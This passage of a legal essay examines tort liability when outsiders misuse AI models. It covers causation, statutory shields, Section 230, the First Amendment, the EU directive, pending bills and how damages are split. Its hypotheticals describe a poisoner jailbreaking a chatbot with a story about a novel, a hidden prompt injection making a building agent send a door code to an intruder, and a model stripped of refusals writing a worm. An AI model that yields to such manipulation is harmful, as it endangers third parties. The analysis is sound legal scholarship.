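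Courts have sometimes made causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband could not rule out that a normal dose would have done the same. The appeals court still upheld his award. It reasoned that overdoses are wrongful because they make such harm more likely, and that this was enough for the judge to find that the overdose had caused her disease. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly omitted a safeguard against jailbreaks could not defeat a suit just by arguing that the jailbreak might have worked anyway.

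For breach, Ramakrishnan proposes a rule between ordinary negligence and strict liability. If the plaintiff proves that a model clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find the developer negligent without other evidence of carelessness. The developer could still win by showing that it had been careful. Under a stronger version of the rule, it would lose unless it showed this. The idea comes from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets jurors infer negligence from an accident that does not usually happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window.

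He suggests several definitions of a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated clear expectations about safety, or whether it did something its developer specifically meant to prevent. His main examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a user's delusion that a relative is plotting to kill the user.

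The choice of definition matters more when someone has deliberately manipulated the model. The first definition would not help the poisoner's partner, because an honest assistant who believed his story about a novel would not have committed a crime. The third would help, because the developer had trained the chatbot to refuse. In the door-code case, the tenant could rely on the second, since people reasonably expect a building's agent not to take orders from strangers. The clinic would probably fail under all three, because the programmer had removed the model's refusals and it then did what he had trained it to do.

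A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design is stricter in some of these cases. It would make the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The bill would not help the partner, because the poisoner was the user and intended the harm. It might help the tenant, because the manipulator was an outsider, but the developer would argue that the management company could have foreseen the attack.

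The malfunction rule works best when a failure is strong evidence of carelessness, and some jailbreaks are much stronger evidence than others. If testers can eventually get past the safeguards of even careful developers, a successful jailbreak does not by itself show negligence. A court could reasonably apply the rule to a chatbot that gave a poisoner detailed help after one sentence about a novel, but require more evidence if he had needed weeks of expert work to get that help.

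## Which statutes and immunities change the answer?

Judges made most of the rules described so far, and a legislature can replace them. In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which ended most suits like *Hamilton*, the New York case against gun makers, regardless of state law on duty or superseding cause. No equivalent statute protects AI developers, though they may be able to use Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses. Other statutes and bills would make a victim's case easier.

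### The gun industry's shield

The act, as printed in the U.S. Code, bars civil suits against gun makers and sellers for harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun. The bar applies to governments as well as victims. A suit can go ahead only if it fits one of six exceptions:

- a suit by a victim against someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in a serious crime
- a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence per se, which means negligence proved by the breach of a safety statute
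- a suit against a maker or seller that knowingly violated a statute on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm
- a suit for breach of contract or warranty
- a suit over a defect in the gun's design or manufacture
- enforcement of federal gun laws by the U.S. attorney general

The exception for defects does not apply if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, because the statute treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. In *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), Illinois's highest court applied this rule to a 13-year-old who had killed his friend with a gun he thought was unloaded. The victim's parents therefore lost their claim that the gun should have had a better safety device.

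Some victims have succeeded with the exception for knowing violations, which lawyers call the predicate exception. In 2019, Connecticut's highest court let relatives of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue Remington for allegedly marketing its rifle unlawfully. The case settled for $73 million. In an article whose abstract Robinette reprints, Tim Lytton and Hillel Levin reject gun companies' frequent argument that illegal marketing can never be a proximate cause of a later shooting. They have the better reading, because the exception exists only for suits over criminal misuse and would never apply if the criminal's act always broke the chain of causation.

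Mexico tried to use the same exception. It sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who illegally sold guns to cartel traffickers. Mexico argued that this made the manufacturers accomplices to those sales.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the gun manufacturers. Justice Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified a particular illegal sale that any manufacturer had helped with. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico itself alleged that the manufacturers treated lawbreaking dealers like all the others. As in *Taamneh*, the Court considered the failure to find and cut off wrongdoers to be indifference, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

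The Court contrasted this with a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed, and gave him special discounts on his largest orders. An AI company would be in a similar position if it offered volume discounts to a customer it knew was running a fraud.

The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers had proximately caused Mexico's losses, so it left Lytton and Levin's argument open.

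### What would a similar shield do for AI?

If Congress copied the gun statute and substituted AI models for guns, the injured man in the poisoning case would lose his ordinary negligence claim, because poisoning someone is criminal misuse. He would probably lose his design-defect claim too, if the statute treated the poisoner's crime as the sole proximate cause. He could still sue for negligent entrustment if the developer knew or reasonably should have known that this user was likely to hurt someone. That standard comes from the gun statute's definition of negligent entrustment and is easier for a victim to meet than the "reason to know" standard in section 390.

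The tenant in the door-code case would keep her claims against the management company, because the gun statute protects makers and sellers, not people who use a gun carelessly. She would lose most of her claims against the developer, but the management company could still sue the developer for breaking a promise about the agent's security.

The dental clinic in the worm case would also lose, unless it persuaded a court that the retrained model was no longer the protected product. A discussion draft from the Office of Sen. Curtis (2026) would make that argument harder for people suing gun makers by extending the makers' immunity to suits over the "misuse, alteration, or modification" of a gun. In an AI statute, the same words would cover suits over an open-weight model whose safeguards a programmer had removed.

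A shield of this kind would not stop every suit against an AI company. *Garcia* did not involve a criminal user, and no person misused OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

The gun statute's rationale fits jailbreaks badly. Congress said it wanted to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals when the gun "functioned as designed and intended." A gun that fires when a murderer pulls the trigger has worked as designed, while a chatbot that helps a poisoner has done something its developer trained it not to do. The rationale fits better when a programmer has retrained the model, since the model then does what its new owner wants.

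Some legislators have proposed narrower shields. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls the general approach a "carrot" because developers get immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, for example, would shield developers if they disclose how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). The bill covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use for their clients, so it would rarely affect cases in which an outsider caused the harm.

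A proposed Illinois law, SB 3444, would matter more. According to *AI Liability*, a blog post that draws on reporting by WIRED, OpenAI supported the bill. It would protect a developer when its model helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer would therefore be protected only against claims over the worst disasters, and the poisoner's partner could still sue. It is hard to see why a developer's duty to pay should end when the damage becomes very large. Illinois has enacted a frontier-AI law, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

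### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The appeals court in *Doe v. MySpace* relied on it to dismiss the suit by the girl whose attacker had contacted her through the site. A company has no such protection for material it is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing.

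A chatbot's answer fits this rule poorly because no other person wrote it. The poisoner typed the questions, but the developer's system generated the advice about poisons and alibis. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but the Court did not decide the issue.

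Developers can reply that models learn from other people's writing and that users decide what to ask. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website in the Ninth Circuit keeps its Section 230 protection unless it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The developers' argument could work for a chatbot that copies a passage from a web page, much as a search engine does. It is weaker in the poisoning case, because the poisoner asked the chatbot for help with something he couldn't work out himself.

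Section 230 also does not apply to claims about something other than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. Their claim was about the app's design. The tenant could similarly argue that, although the stranger wrote the hidden instruction, she is suing because the agent sent him a door code, not because anyone published his email.

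A website that only hosts models that others upload has a better claim to protection. If such a site had distributed the weights used to write the worm, it could argue that the developer provided them.

Courts have rarely had to decide how Section 230 applies to text that a model writes. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, but OpenAI included it among its defenses in *Raine*, the suit over Adam Raine's suicide.

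### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits tort suits as well as criminal laws, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using government power. An AI company can argue that a chatbot's answers are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them.

Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, the First Amendment does not protect all of them. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can't punish someone for advocating crime unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This would protect a general argument for political violence, but courts may treat instructions for committing a crime differently. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a book whose directions the contract killer had followed.

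*Rice* is of limited help to the poisoner's partner because the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. An AI developer that trained its chatbot to refuse such requests would not agree to that. It would cite *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), in which a 14-year-old had died after apparently trying a dangerous practice described in a magazine article. An appeals court threw out the verdict against the magazine because the article had not urged readers to try it.

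*Weirum*, the radio-contest case, is better for victims in California. The court rejected the station's First Amendment defense, reasoning that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act." Here too, the ruling helps a victim more if the chatbot encouraged a particular user than if it only supplied facts.

The free-speech defense is weakest when an AI agent acts, because sending a door code or moving money is not expression in any ordinary sense. Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. Courts have held that computer code can be speech, but in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did. The dental clinic could likewise argue that it is suing over what the model can do to computers, not over any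 idea the weights express.

The judge in *Garcia* did not decide whether a chatbot's answers are speech, and the case settled before any appeal. OpenAI has also raised the speech defense in the Tumbler Ridge suits, but Judge Corley had not ruled on it by December 5, 2026.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Yao points out that courts must still decide how to allocate responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

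The statute expressly preserves other defenses. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or business.

AB 316 therefore changes little when an outsider caused the harm. In the door-code case, the management company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The company could still argue that the stranger's crime was a superseding cause, that the attack was unforeseeable, or that the developer deserved most of the blame. The statute matters more in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where there is no human manipulator to blame.

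### The European Union's directive

Under Article 13(1) of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a company owes the victim. Recital 55, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity, which fits prompt injection well.

The victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Besides counting software as a product, in Article 4(1), the directive makes this easier in several ways:

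- **Article 7** makes a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.
- **Articles 9 and 10** let courts order a company to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. The company can rebut the presumption.
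- **Article 11(2)** stops a maker from escaping liability because a defect appeared after the sale, if the cause was a software update, or the lack of one needed for safety, that was within the maker's control.

The directive would help the tenant sue the developer, which is her harder claim in the United States. It would not make the management company liable merely for using the agent, because it mainly covers makers, importers and others who supply products. She could recover for her injuries, but Article 6 does not cover a purely financial loss such as a stolen deposit.

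The partner in the poisoning case might face the argument that his claim concerns information, which Recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product. In *KRONE* (2021), a newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The partner would have to argue, as he would under *Garcia*, that the defect was in the chatbot's safeguards, not in the information it supplied.

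Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as a maker. A business that retrains an open-weight model and sells the result could therefore be liable for its defects.

The starting date in Article 2(1), December 9, 2026, is also the deadline for member states to adopt the directive into national law. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

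The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims suing over a company's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. A European who wants to sue a deployer for negligence, or who has lost only money, must therefore rely mostly on national law.

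### Who would pay under the American bills?

Congress has not yet enacted liability rules for AI misuse. As of mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, as reported by Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The main proposals treat harm caused by an outsider differently:

| Proposal | Stage | Who would pay when an outsider caused the harm? |
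|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | The developer, if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | The developer, if the harm counts as its model's unintended action against a third party |
| CLAIM Act | Draft announced in October 2026 | More often the developer, because third parties could sue it more easily |
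| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 and later revised | Mainly a matter for existing state law |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Mainly a matter for existing state law |

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim, so a victim would not have to persuade a state court that AI is a product. Its design-defect test, as reprinted by congress.wiki, closely follows the Restatement's. Under an exception, a "manifestly unreasonable" design could be defective even without a better alternative. Misuse by an outsider is often a "foreseeable" risk, so the poisoner's partner and the tenant could both use this test. They would still have to show that better safeguards were practical and would have prevented the injury.

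*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties." The tenant would have a good claim under that description, since the developer never intended its model to let in an intruder. The developer might reply that the stranger intended the result, so the final text should specify whose intention counts. The partner would have a weaker claim, because the chatbot gave advice but the poisoner acted on it. The clinic's claim would be weaker still, because the programmer had trained the model to write the worm.

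The SAFE AI Act also includes civil penalties for companies that break its rules. These penalties may deter carelessness, but they do not compensate the person who was hurt. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as a "floor" that would let states adopt stronger protections.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act addresses compensation more directly. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

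*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. The federal duty could defeat the argument that developers owe strangers no duty of care. But if the override also displaced negligence suits under state law, victims might lose more than they gained. The effect on victims would also depend on whether they could sue for damages under the federal duty or only the government could enforce it.

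State legislatures could adopt a model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which would treat a frontier developer as a manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. That exception would probably protect the developer in the worm case. The institute's separate bill on catastrophes would protect the clinic better, because it covers modified versions of a released model. The institute also proposes canceling contracts that force a deployer to reimburse a frontier developer for this liability.

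Haykel describes a different approach, the "net," in which a no-fault fund would pay people harmed by AI agents without anyone having to decide who was to blame. The United States already compensates some people injured by vaccines this way, using a tax on each dose. A fund could pay the tenant even if nobody found the intruder and both companies had been careful. But if every developer paid the same amount into the fund, a developer would save nothing by improving its safeguards.

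### When breaking a statute proves negligence

A safety statute can help a victim even if it contains no rule about compensation. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant that breaks such a statute without a good excuse has failed to take reasonable care. Everytown Law's *V. Negligence Per Se Exception* lists three requirements: the defendant violated a statute, the statute was meant to prevent this type of harm, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. In some other states, it is only evidence of negligence. The victim must still prove causation.

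Even when a violation is obvious, a claim can fail because the statute was meant to prevent a different type of harm. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens required by law, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the shipowner was not liable because the law was meant to prevent the spread of disease.

The stolen-car cases show how much a statute's wording can matter. In *Ney v. Yellow Cab* (1954), a driver left a taxi unattended with its engine running, in violation of Illinois law, and a thief crashed it into another car. The Illinois Supreme Court treated the law as a public safety measure and allowed the violation as evidence of negligence. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court could not use San Francisco's similar ordinance that way, because the ordinance said that a violation would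 have no bearing on civil suits.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the safety of frontier AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It mainly addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The partner and the tenant would therefore struggle to show that the statute was meant to prevent what happened to them. The clinic might have a stronger argument if the worm caused damage on that scale.

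Even then, the clinic would have to show that the violation caused its loss. Failing to publish the framework would not itself have damaged the clinic's computers, so the clinic would need evidence that preparing it would have led the developer to test the model more carefully or to keep the weights private.

A statute that sets binding safety standards would be more useful to victims than one that only requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, so a victim could point to a specific safeguard the developer had failed to provide. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Releasing one without approval would be illegal but would not necessarily prove that its safeguards were poor. Similarly, in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical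 license was not evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly.

A developer that obeys a safety statute can still lose a lawsuit, because under section 16 of the Third Restatement a jury can find that a careful company would have done more than the statute required.

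## How are damages divided between the wrongdoer and those who made the harm possible?

When a victim wins against a developer or deployer, how much she collects depends largely on who must cover the share owed by the person who intended the harm. That person often cannot be found or has no money.

Suppose the intruder in the door-code case leaves the tenant permanently disabled, and her losses come to $10 million. A jury finds the intruder 60 percent responsible, the management company 25 percent and the developer of the model 15 percent. The police never find the intruder. In some states the tenant can collect the full $10 million from the two companies, while in others she can collect only $4 million.

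### How a jury sets the percentages

Under comparative responsibility, a jury divides responsibility for a loss into percentages that add up to 100. A careless victim gets a percentage too, which reduces what she can recover. Almost every state now uses some version of this system, and in response the American Law Institute published a volume of the Third Restatement on apportionment in 2000.

Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, explains that under the Restatement, jurors should consider both fault and causation. They can look at how unreasonable each party's conduct was, what each party intended, and how strongly the conduct contributed to the harm. The Restatement's drafters admitted that nobody can precisely compare an intentional wrong with a careless one, but thought juries routinely make judgments of that kind.

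In the tenant's case, the jury might ask whether the developer had warned the management company about hidden instructions, and whether the company had ignored it. Yao complains that people debating AI liability tend to look for a single responsible party and neglect the tools tort law already has for dividing a loss among several. The agent's log would help divide the loss because it could show whether the attack succeeded through a weakness in the model, an excessive permission, or both.

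### Who pays the missing share?

Under **joint and several liability**, the traditional rule, each defendant at fault is liable for the entire judgment regardless of its percentage of fault, as The Florida Bar explains. The victim can collect the full amount from any defendant who has the money. If one defendant cannot pay, the others bear the loss.

Under **several liability**, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the victim bears the loss if one of them cannot pay.

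**Reallocation** starts with the same percentages but divides any share that cannot be collected among the remaining parties in proportion to their responsibility. A victim who was partly at fault usually bears part of that share too.

Many states combine these rules. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for noneconomic losses, such as pain. For this example, assume that $3 million of the tenant's loss is economic and $7 million is noneconomic.

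Under Section 14 of the Restatement's apportionment volume, a defendant that failed to protect someone from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" is liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. If the rule applies only to the management company, the company is also liable for the intruder's 60 percent, and the developer owes only its own 15 percent.

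| Rule | Management company owes | Developer owes | Tenant can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Several | 25% × $10 million = $2.5 million | 15% × $10 million = $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Reallocation | $2.5 million + (25/40 × $6 million) = $6.25 million | $1.5 million + (15/40 × $6 million) = $3.75 million | $10 million |
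| California's mixed rule | Up to $3 million + (25% × $7 million) = $4.75 million | Up to $3 million + (15% × $7 million) = $4.05 million | $3 million + (40% × $7 million) = $5.8 million |
| Section 14, company only | Up to $2.5 million + $6 million = $8.5 million | $1.5 million | $10 million |

If section 14 applied to both companies, the developer could owe up to $7.5 million and the management company up to $8.5 million, but the tenant could not collect more than her $10 million loss in total.

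Some courts leave the criminal out of the percentages, so the jury would divide 100 percent of the responsibility between the two companies. If it kept the ratio of 25 to 15, the management company would be 62.5 percent responsible and the developer 37.5 percent, and each would pay the same amount as under reallocation.

If the police did find the intruder, he would owe the full $10 million under the Restatement. An intentional wrongdoer cannot reduce what he owes the victim by pointing out that somebody else was careless.

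### Which AI companies does section 14 cover?

The management company is an easy case. It had a duty to take reasonable care to keep intruders out, and an intruder beat the tenant. Lawyers call this the "very duty" rule, because the defendant had a duty to guard against the very crime that occurred.

The developer can again argue that it is only a supplier and has no duty to protect this tenant in particular. The tenant could answer that resistance to prompt injection exists only to stop people who want to misuse an agent. Her argument would be stronger if the developer had sold the agent specifically to control doors, because a break-in would then be one of the main dangers the developer should have designed against.

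The man in the poisoning case could similarly argue that a chatbot's refusals are meant to prevent a specific type of intentional wrong. But section 14 was written mainly with landlords and similar defendants in mind, and a court that doubts whether developers owe strangers any duty is unlikely to make a developer pay the poisoner's share of the damages as well.

The rule is less certain to help people who lose only money. Bublick notes that the Restatement sets apart several kinds of claims for purely financial loss, including fraud and misrepresentation, because special policies may make ordinary apportionment inappropriate. A court would have to decide separately how to divide the loss if a hijacked agent sent a tenant's deposit to a thief.

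### Should a jury compare a crime with carelessness?

The size of the missing share matters most in states with several liability. The Nebraska lawsuit over Brandon Teena's murder shows how large the effect can be. Brandon reported being raped by two men to the county sheriff, who made no arrests, and the men murdered Brandon within the week. When the family sued the county, the trial judge assigned the murderers 85 percent of the $80,000 in noneconomic damages. After the judge made a small reduction for Brandon's supposed carelessness and added economic losses, the county owed only $17,360.97. Nebraska's highest court reversed, holding that state law did not allow courts to compare the county's negligence with the murderers' intentional wrong.

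Courts in Louisiana, Tennessee and Florida also refused to let careless defendants reduce what they owed this way, but legislatures in two of those states have since changed the law.

#### *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation*

In 1988, an intruder climbed through Christi Veazey's bedroom window at a Louisiana apartment complex and raped her. He was never identified. In *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation Associates, Ltd* (1994), the Louisiana Supreme Court found substantial evidence that the complex's management had misrepresented its security and provided inadequate window locks and poor lighting. The jury set her damages at $180,000 and assigned her 40 percent of the fault, but the trial judge overturned the fault finding and made the management company pay the whole amount.

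The company argued that the jury should have been allowed to assign a share of the fault to the rapist. The state's highest court disagreed for three reasons. First, a company should not benefit from a crime it had a duty to prevent. Second, comparing the company's fault with the rapist's would weaken the company's incentive to take care, since "any rational juror will apportion the lion's share" of the fault to the criminal (quoted in Louisiana Court of Appeal, 1996). Third, intentional and careless wrongs differ in kind, so jurors have no common scale for them. The court did not, however, forbid such comparisons in every case.

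In 1996, the legislature required juries to assign fault to everyone who contributed to an injury, including people whose identity is unknown. In *Kenneth Turner versus Shop Rite, Inc., et al*, two men beat a casino customer in the parking lot. The Louisiana Court of Appeal held that the attackers' share of the fault must reduce what the customer could recover from the casino. If Veazey's case arose today, she probably could not recover the rapist's share of the damages.

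#### *Turner v. Jordan*

The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Turner v. Jordan* (1997) concerned a psychiatrist, Harold Jordan, who described a hospital patient as "aggressive, grandiose, intimidating, combative, and dangerous." Jordan planned to discharge the patient but, according to an expert witness, did not medicate him adequately, restrain him or move him elsewhere. That night the patient severely beat a nurse, Emma Turner. The jury awarded $1,186,000 and assigned all the fault to Jordan and none to the patient.

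The trial judge ordered a new trial because he thought the patient must bear some of the fault. The Supreme Court reinstated the verdict, holding that a jury should not compare a defendant's negligence with an intentional act if that act was the foreseeable risk the defendant had created. A defendant can still argue that the crime was unforeseeable or that it owed no duty. But once the victim has won on those points, the defendant cannot use the crime to reduce the damages it owes.

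This reasoning would help victims in a case like Tumbler Ridge only if a court first recognized that the company had a duty to act on what its reviewers knew, because without that duty there would be no damages to divide.

#### *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald*

In 1993, an unknown gunman shot Lawrence McDonald in a Wal-Mart parking lot in Jacksonville. A jury found Wal-Mart 75 percent negligent and the shopping center's owner, Merrill Crossings, 25 percent. The gunman was not on the verdict form. Florida's comparative fault statute excluded suits "based upon an intentional tort," and the Florida Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997) that this exclusion covered a negligence suit over a shooting. The court thought it would be irrational to let businesses pay less because of the crime their security was supposed to prevent.

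Florida's legislature partly reversed that rule in 2023. When a lawful visitor sues a property's owner, operator or manager over a crime, the Florida Statutes' *Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties* (2025) requires the jury to consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the injury. The statute would cover the tenant's claim against the management company, but it might not cover her claim against the developer, because the developer did not own or manage the building. The statute does not mention AI companies, so the plaintiffs in the Florida State University suits can argue that *Merrill Crossings* still applies to OpenAI.

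### The argument for comparison

Other courts think a careless defendant should pay only for its own share of the blame. In a California case about an assault at a bar, the jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the attacker. The appeals court said ignoring his share would violate the "common sense notion that a more culpable party should bear the financial burden."

An Indiana appeals court adopted section 14 in 2012 in a suit over the killing of a motel guest, reasoning that joint and several liability was "appropriate and just" for a defendant that had failed to prevent a foreseeable crime (Case Clips (2012)). The state's highest court rejected it the next year. The court found that Indiana's comparative fault statute expressly includes intentional acts and abolishes joint and several liability (*Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), reprinted in Case Clips). The statute also bars defendants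 from seeking reimbursement from each other, so under section 14 the motel's owner would have had to pay the killer's share with no right to recover it from him. The court cited similar rulings in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota. Utah's highest court has also read that state's statute to include intentional wrongs (opinion published by Justia).

These decisions depend heavily on the wording of statutes, which courts must follow. As a matter of policy, the argument about culpability is weaker when nobody can find the criminal. Several liability then leaves $6 million of the loss with the tenant, who did nothing wrong, instead of making the more culpable party pay.

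The concern about incentives in *Veazey* is also sound. In the earlier example of the Hand formula, having employees approve every door code cost $2 million a year, and the expected yearly loss without that step was $4.5 million. A careless company that had to pay for the whole loss would save money by adding the step, but if it expected to pay only a quarter, or about $1.1 million a year, it would save money by leaving the step out.

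It is still somewhat harsh to make a company that was 25 percent responsible pay for 85 percent of the loss. Section 14 is a reasonable compromise because it imposes that burden only on defendants that had a duty to guard against the crime. It also keeps the percentages of responsibility, so a company that pays the criminal's share knows how much it can seek from him if he is ever found.

States have moved in different directions. Connecticut's highest court decided in 1998 that juries should compare intentional and careless wrongs, but the legislature soon reversed that decision. Georgia has become stricter about counting the criminal's fault. BCLP's *Georgia Supreme Court Takes Aim at Premises Liability and Apportionment* reports that a jury there cannot refuse to assign fault to an absent wrongdoer if the evidence compels it. A verdict like the one in *Turner*, which assigned no fault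 to the attacker, would be hard to defend in Georgia.

### The World Trade Center verdict

Jurors sometimes put most of the fault on the party that failed to prevent a crime rather than on the criminal, contrary to what the court in *Veazey* assumed. The best-known example comes from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which also led to the Port Authority's failed suit against fertilizer makers. Terrorists set off a bomb in a rented van in the public garage beneath the buildings, killing six people. Victims sued the Port Authority, which owned the complex, for failing to secure the garage.

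The Port Authority had received detailed warnings. The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig* (2011) describes a 1985 report in which an outside consultant called bombing attempts "probable" and the center "highly vulnerable through the parking lot." The agency's planning office also considered that someone might leave a vehicle with a time bomb in the public parking area, but it rated that risk as low, and the agency decided to keep the garage open to the public.

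In 2005, a jury found the Port Authority 68 percent at fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the terrorists 32 percent. Newspapers condemned the verdict, and one called it "obviously irrational."

The percentages greatly affected how much the Port Authority owed. Under New York law, a defendant with a minority of the fault generally pays only its own share of noneconomic damages, although it can still owe all the economic damages. As FindLaw explains, the Port Authority lost this protection because the jury put its share above 50 percent. If the jury had reversed the two percentages, the agency would have owed only 32 percent of the damages for pain and suffering.

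Bublick argues in *Upside Down* (2008) that the verdict was defensible because the jurors were dividing only civil responsibility, which is one part of legal responsibility, and the terrorists were already serving more than life in prison. She thinks the mistake was asking jurors to make the comparison at all, because the terrorists' fault, however great, did not reduce the agency's. The appeals court that upheld the verdict in 2008 also said the verdict was "neither properly nor intelligently understood as absolving the terrorists," according to Buildings' *Terrorism Liabilities*.

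Bublick found similar results elsewhere. An Arizona jury held a 911 operator who had given a call too low a priority more responsible for the caller's murder than the ex-boyfriend who killed her. In Kentucky, jurors blamed a Catholic diocese more than the teacher who had abused a child. These examples show that a company cannot count on a small share of the damages just because someone else committed the crime. How often juries reach such verdicts is unclear, because the examples come only from cases that reached appeals courts. An AI developer whose own testers had described the attack in advance would be especially vulnerable to being assigned a large share.

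The Port Authority eventually won for a different reason. In 2011, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that the agency was immune because its security decisions were a governmental function. The court reversed a judgment of $824,100.06 for one victim, Antonio Ruiz, though NBC New York reported that most of the other claims had already settled. The court did not reject the jury's percentages, and a private AI company could not use the same immunity. A public housing authority that let an AI agent issue door codes might try to claim it.

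### Moving the cost between companies

A company may end up paying more or less than it owes the victim, because defendants can shift the cost among themselves afterward through the general law or their contracts.

A defendant that has paid more than its share of a loss can seek **contribution** from others who are liable for the same loss. Suppose the tenant lives in a state with joint and several liability and collects all $10 million from the developer. If the court divides the intruder's missing share in proportion to fault, the developer can recover $6.25 million from the management company. If the management company is bankrupt, the developer bears that amount too. Contribution is usually unnecessary under several liability, because each defendant has paid only its own share.

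The intruder would be liable for contribution as well. Courts traditionally went further and made an intentional wrongdoer reimburse a careless one in full. Under the Restatement, each instead bears its own percentage of the damages, and an intentional wrongdoer who has paid more than that share can even seek contribution from a careless one. Bublick finds that hard to justify, and it would be odd if the intruder could beat the tenant and then recover part of the damages from the developer.

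**Indemnity** shifts an entire loss from one party to another, often because a contract requires it. After the verdict in *Merrill Crossings*, the shopping center's owner won a judgment against Wal-Mart for indemnity and legal fees, even though the jury had found the owner 25 percent negligent. McDonald could still collect from either the owner or Wal-Mart.

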